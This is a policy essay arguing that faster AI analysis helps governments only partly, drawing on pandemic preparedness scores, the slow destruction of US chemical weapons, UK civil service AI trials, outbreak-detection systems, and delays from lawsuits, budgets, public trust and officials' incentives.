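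Preparedness is probably still worth having. *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19* cites earlier research in which a 10% higher self-assessment score was associated with 14–20% fewer outbreaks that crossed borders. But a laboratory that can stop a small outbreak may not be enough in a pandemic if the president ignores its results. Bollyky and colleagues think the scores miss the effects of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. This is a serious difficulty for AI advice, because better plans and laboratory software would raise a country's score without changing its political leadership.

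### Twenty-six years to destroy chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

In 1985, twelve years before the treaty, the US Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons by 1994. The work was dangerous because many of the weapons were ageing rockets that held nerve agent next to explosives. The army planned to burn the weapons in incinerators close to where it stored them. People living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado feared toxic smoke, and in 1996 Congress stopped work on incinerators at those two sites until the army had studied alternatives.

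By early 2012 the army had destroyed about 90% of the stockpile, mostly in incinerators elsewhere. The last 10% took another eleven years. Both states eventually got plants that mainly used chemical neutralisation, which the residents preferred, but the Kentucky plant did not start destroying weapons until 2019.

Better engineering could have saved some of this time. An AI might have designed an acceptable neutralisation plant in the 1980s, before the army committed to incinerators. It might also have calculated the risk from the smoke more accurately, though residents who distrusted the army might not have believed its AI either. Contractors would still have needed permits and years to build and test any plant.

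Destruction can go much faster. Within a year of Syria joining the convention in 2013, other countries had shipped out the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared, and an American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of them at sea in six weeks. The chemicals were mostly liquids in bulk containers, which are far easier to handle than armed rockets, and nobody lived near the ship. But this work covered only what Syria had chosen to declare. The declaration was incomplete, and UN-backed investigators concluded that Syria used sarin again in 2017.

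### What AI has done for officials so far

Trials in government offices have mostly measured time. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In its own trial with 1,000 licences, Britain's business department also observed some users at work. They summarised documents faster and better with the assistant, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department's 2025 evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. Today's AI would do much better on the spreadsheets, but that might not change the overall finding, since an official who writes a memo in half the time may still wait a month for a reply.

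AI seems more valuable where a backlog of reading is holding up work. In 2025 a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and found nearly the same themes as officials did. Another tool, Extract, turns old planning records and maps into usable data in about three minutes each, compared with one to two hours by hand. Planners can then see more quickly which rules apply to a site, but they still have to decide whether to allow building there.

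Outbreak detection also involves a huge amount of reading. Health Sentinel, an AI system that India's disease control agency has used since 2022, had scanned more than 300 million news articles by 2025, more than any team of people could have read. It picked out about 95,000 health events, and experts shortlisted roughly 3,500 as possible outbreaks. Worldwide, WHO systems analysed more than 1.2 million signals in 2024, and staff verified 494 of them, or about one in 2,400, as threats to public health.

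Developers can easily count the articles these systems process, but it is much harder to show that an alert made officials act earlier or kept an outbreak small, so the evidence of results is weaker. Each alert also creates work for people, who must phone a clinic, collect samples and send them to a laboratory. The WHO expected to lose more than a fifth of its workforce by mid-2026, after the United States withdrew. AI can sort signals for the remaining staff, but people still have to collect the samples.

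A superhuman adviser could do more than today's tools, such as telling a health minister which ten clinics most need a refrigerator, noticing that two agencies are each waiting for the other to act, and training nurses in any language. This could be the most useful form of AI advice for a small country with few epidemiologists, because the government already wants the result and lacks only the expertise.

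### Authority, money and people's trust

Faster analysis doesn't shorten the other steps in a project. Suppose a vaccine factory takes 48 months: 12 to prepare applications, 6 for officials to decide, 12 in court and 18 to build. If AI cuts the preparation to 1 month and the officials' decision to 3, the factory still takes 34 months, 30 of them for litigation and construction. Better robots might eventually speed up construction, but only a change in the law could limit who may sue.

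Lawsuits can delay a project even when they fail. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 American appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 about environmental reviews. The agencies won about 80% of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agencies had finished their reviews. AI could help agencies write reviews with fewer mistakes, but it could also help opponents find more grounds to sue. Some such lawsuits are justified, since about one in five of those in the study succeeded.

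Opponents who lose a vote can also win control of the agency that carries out the law. In 2022 Congress created a fund for clean energy and energy efficiency projects, with no Republican votes. The Environmental Protection Agency awarded $20 billion of it to non-profit groups in 2024 and moved the money into accounts at Citibank. In March 2025, under President Trump, the agency terminated the grants. The groups, which had already lost access to the accounts, sued. Better advice could have led the Democrats to spend the money sooner or write firmer contracts, but a lack of information about how to run the grants was not the reason the new officials cancelled them.

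Budgets are a more ordinary limit. Voters seldom reward spending on preparedness, so a ministry may have an excellent plan and no money for it. In 2025 the WHO helped seven countries map their spending on health security, which revealed duplication and shortfalls. An AI could do this for every country and move wasted money to where it was needed, but the ministries losing money would have to agree, and it would help less in countries with no money to reallocate.

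Trust is harder to transfer. Just as some people turned down free Covid-19 vaccines, families may hide sick relatives from health workers they fear. Bollyky and colleagues describe how Liberia dealt with this during its Ebola epidemic by training youth leaders, pastors and imams to check on households every day. An AI could have written and translated the training material, and might well have advised recruiting the pastors, but families opened their doors because they knew the people visiting them.

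Finally, officials need a reason to use what they know. A regulator who approves a factory that later leaks will get the blame, but nobody will trace a death in the next pandemic to an approval that came a year late. AI could change this a little by showing ministers where each application is stuck, or by giving a cautious official an independent assessment to point to. These would speed up approval only if the minister wants the factory built.

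Governments have similar reasons to keep quiet about outbreaks. AI makes secrecy harder, because the WHO can use it to find signs of an epidemic in local news and then ask the government to confirm them. The International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours, but the WHO cannot send in a team without the government's permission. Countries that report promptly can also suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. AI might have found the variant sooner, but South Africa would still have faced travel bans for announcing it.
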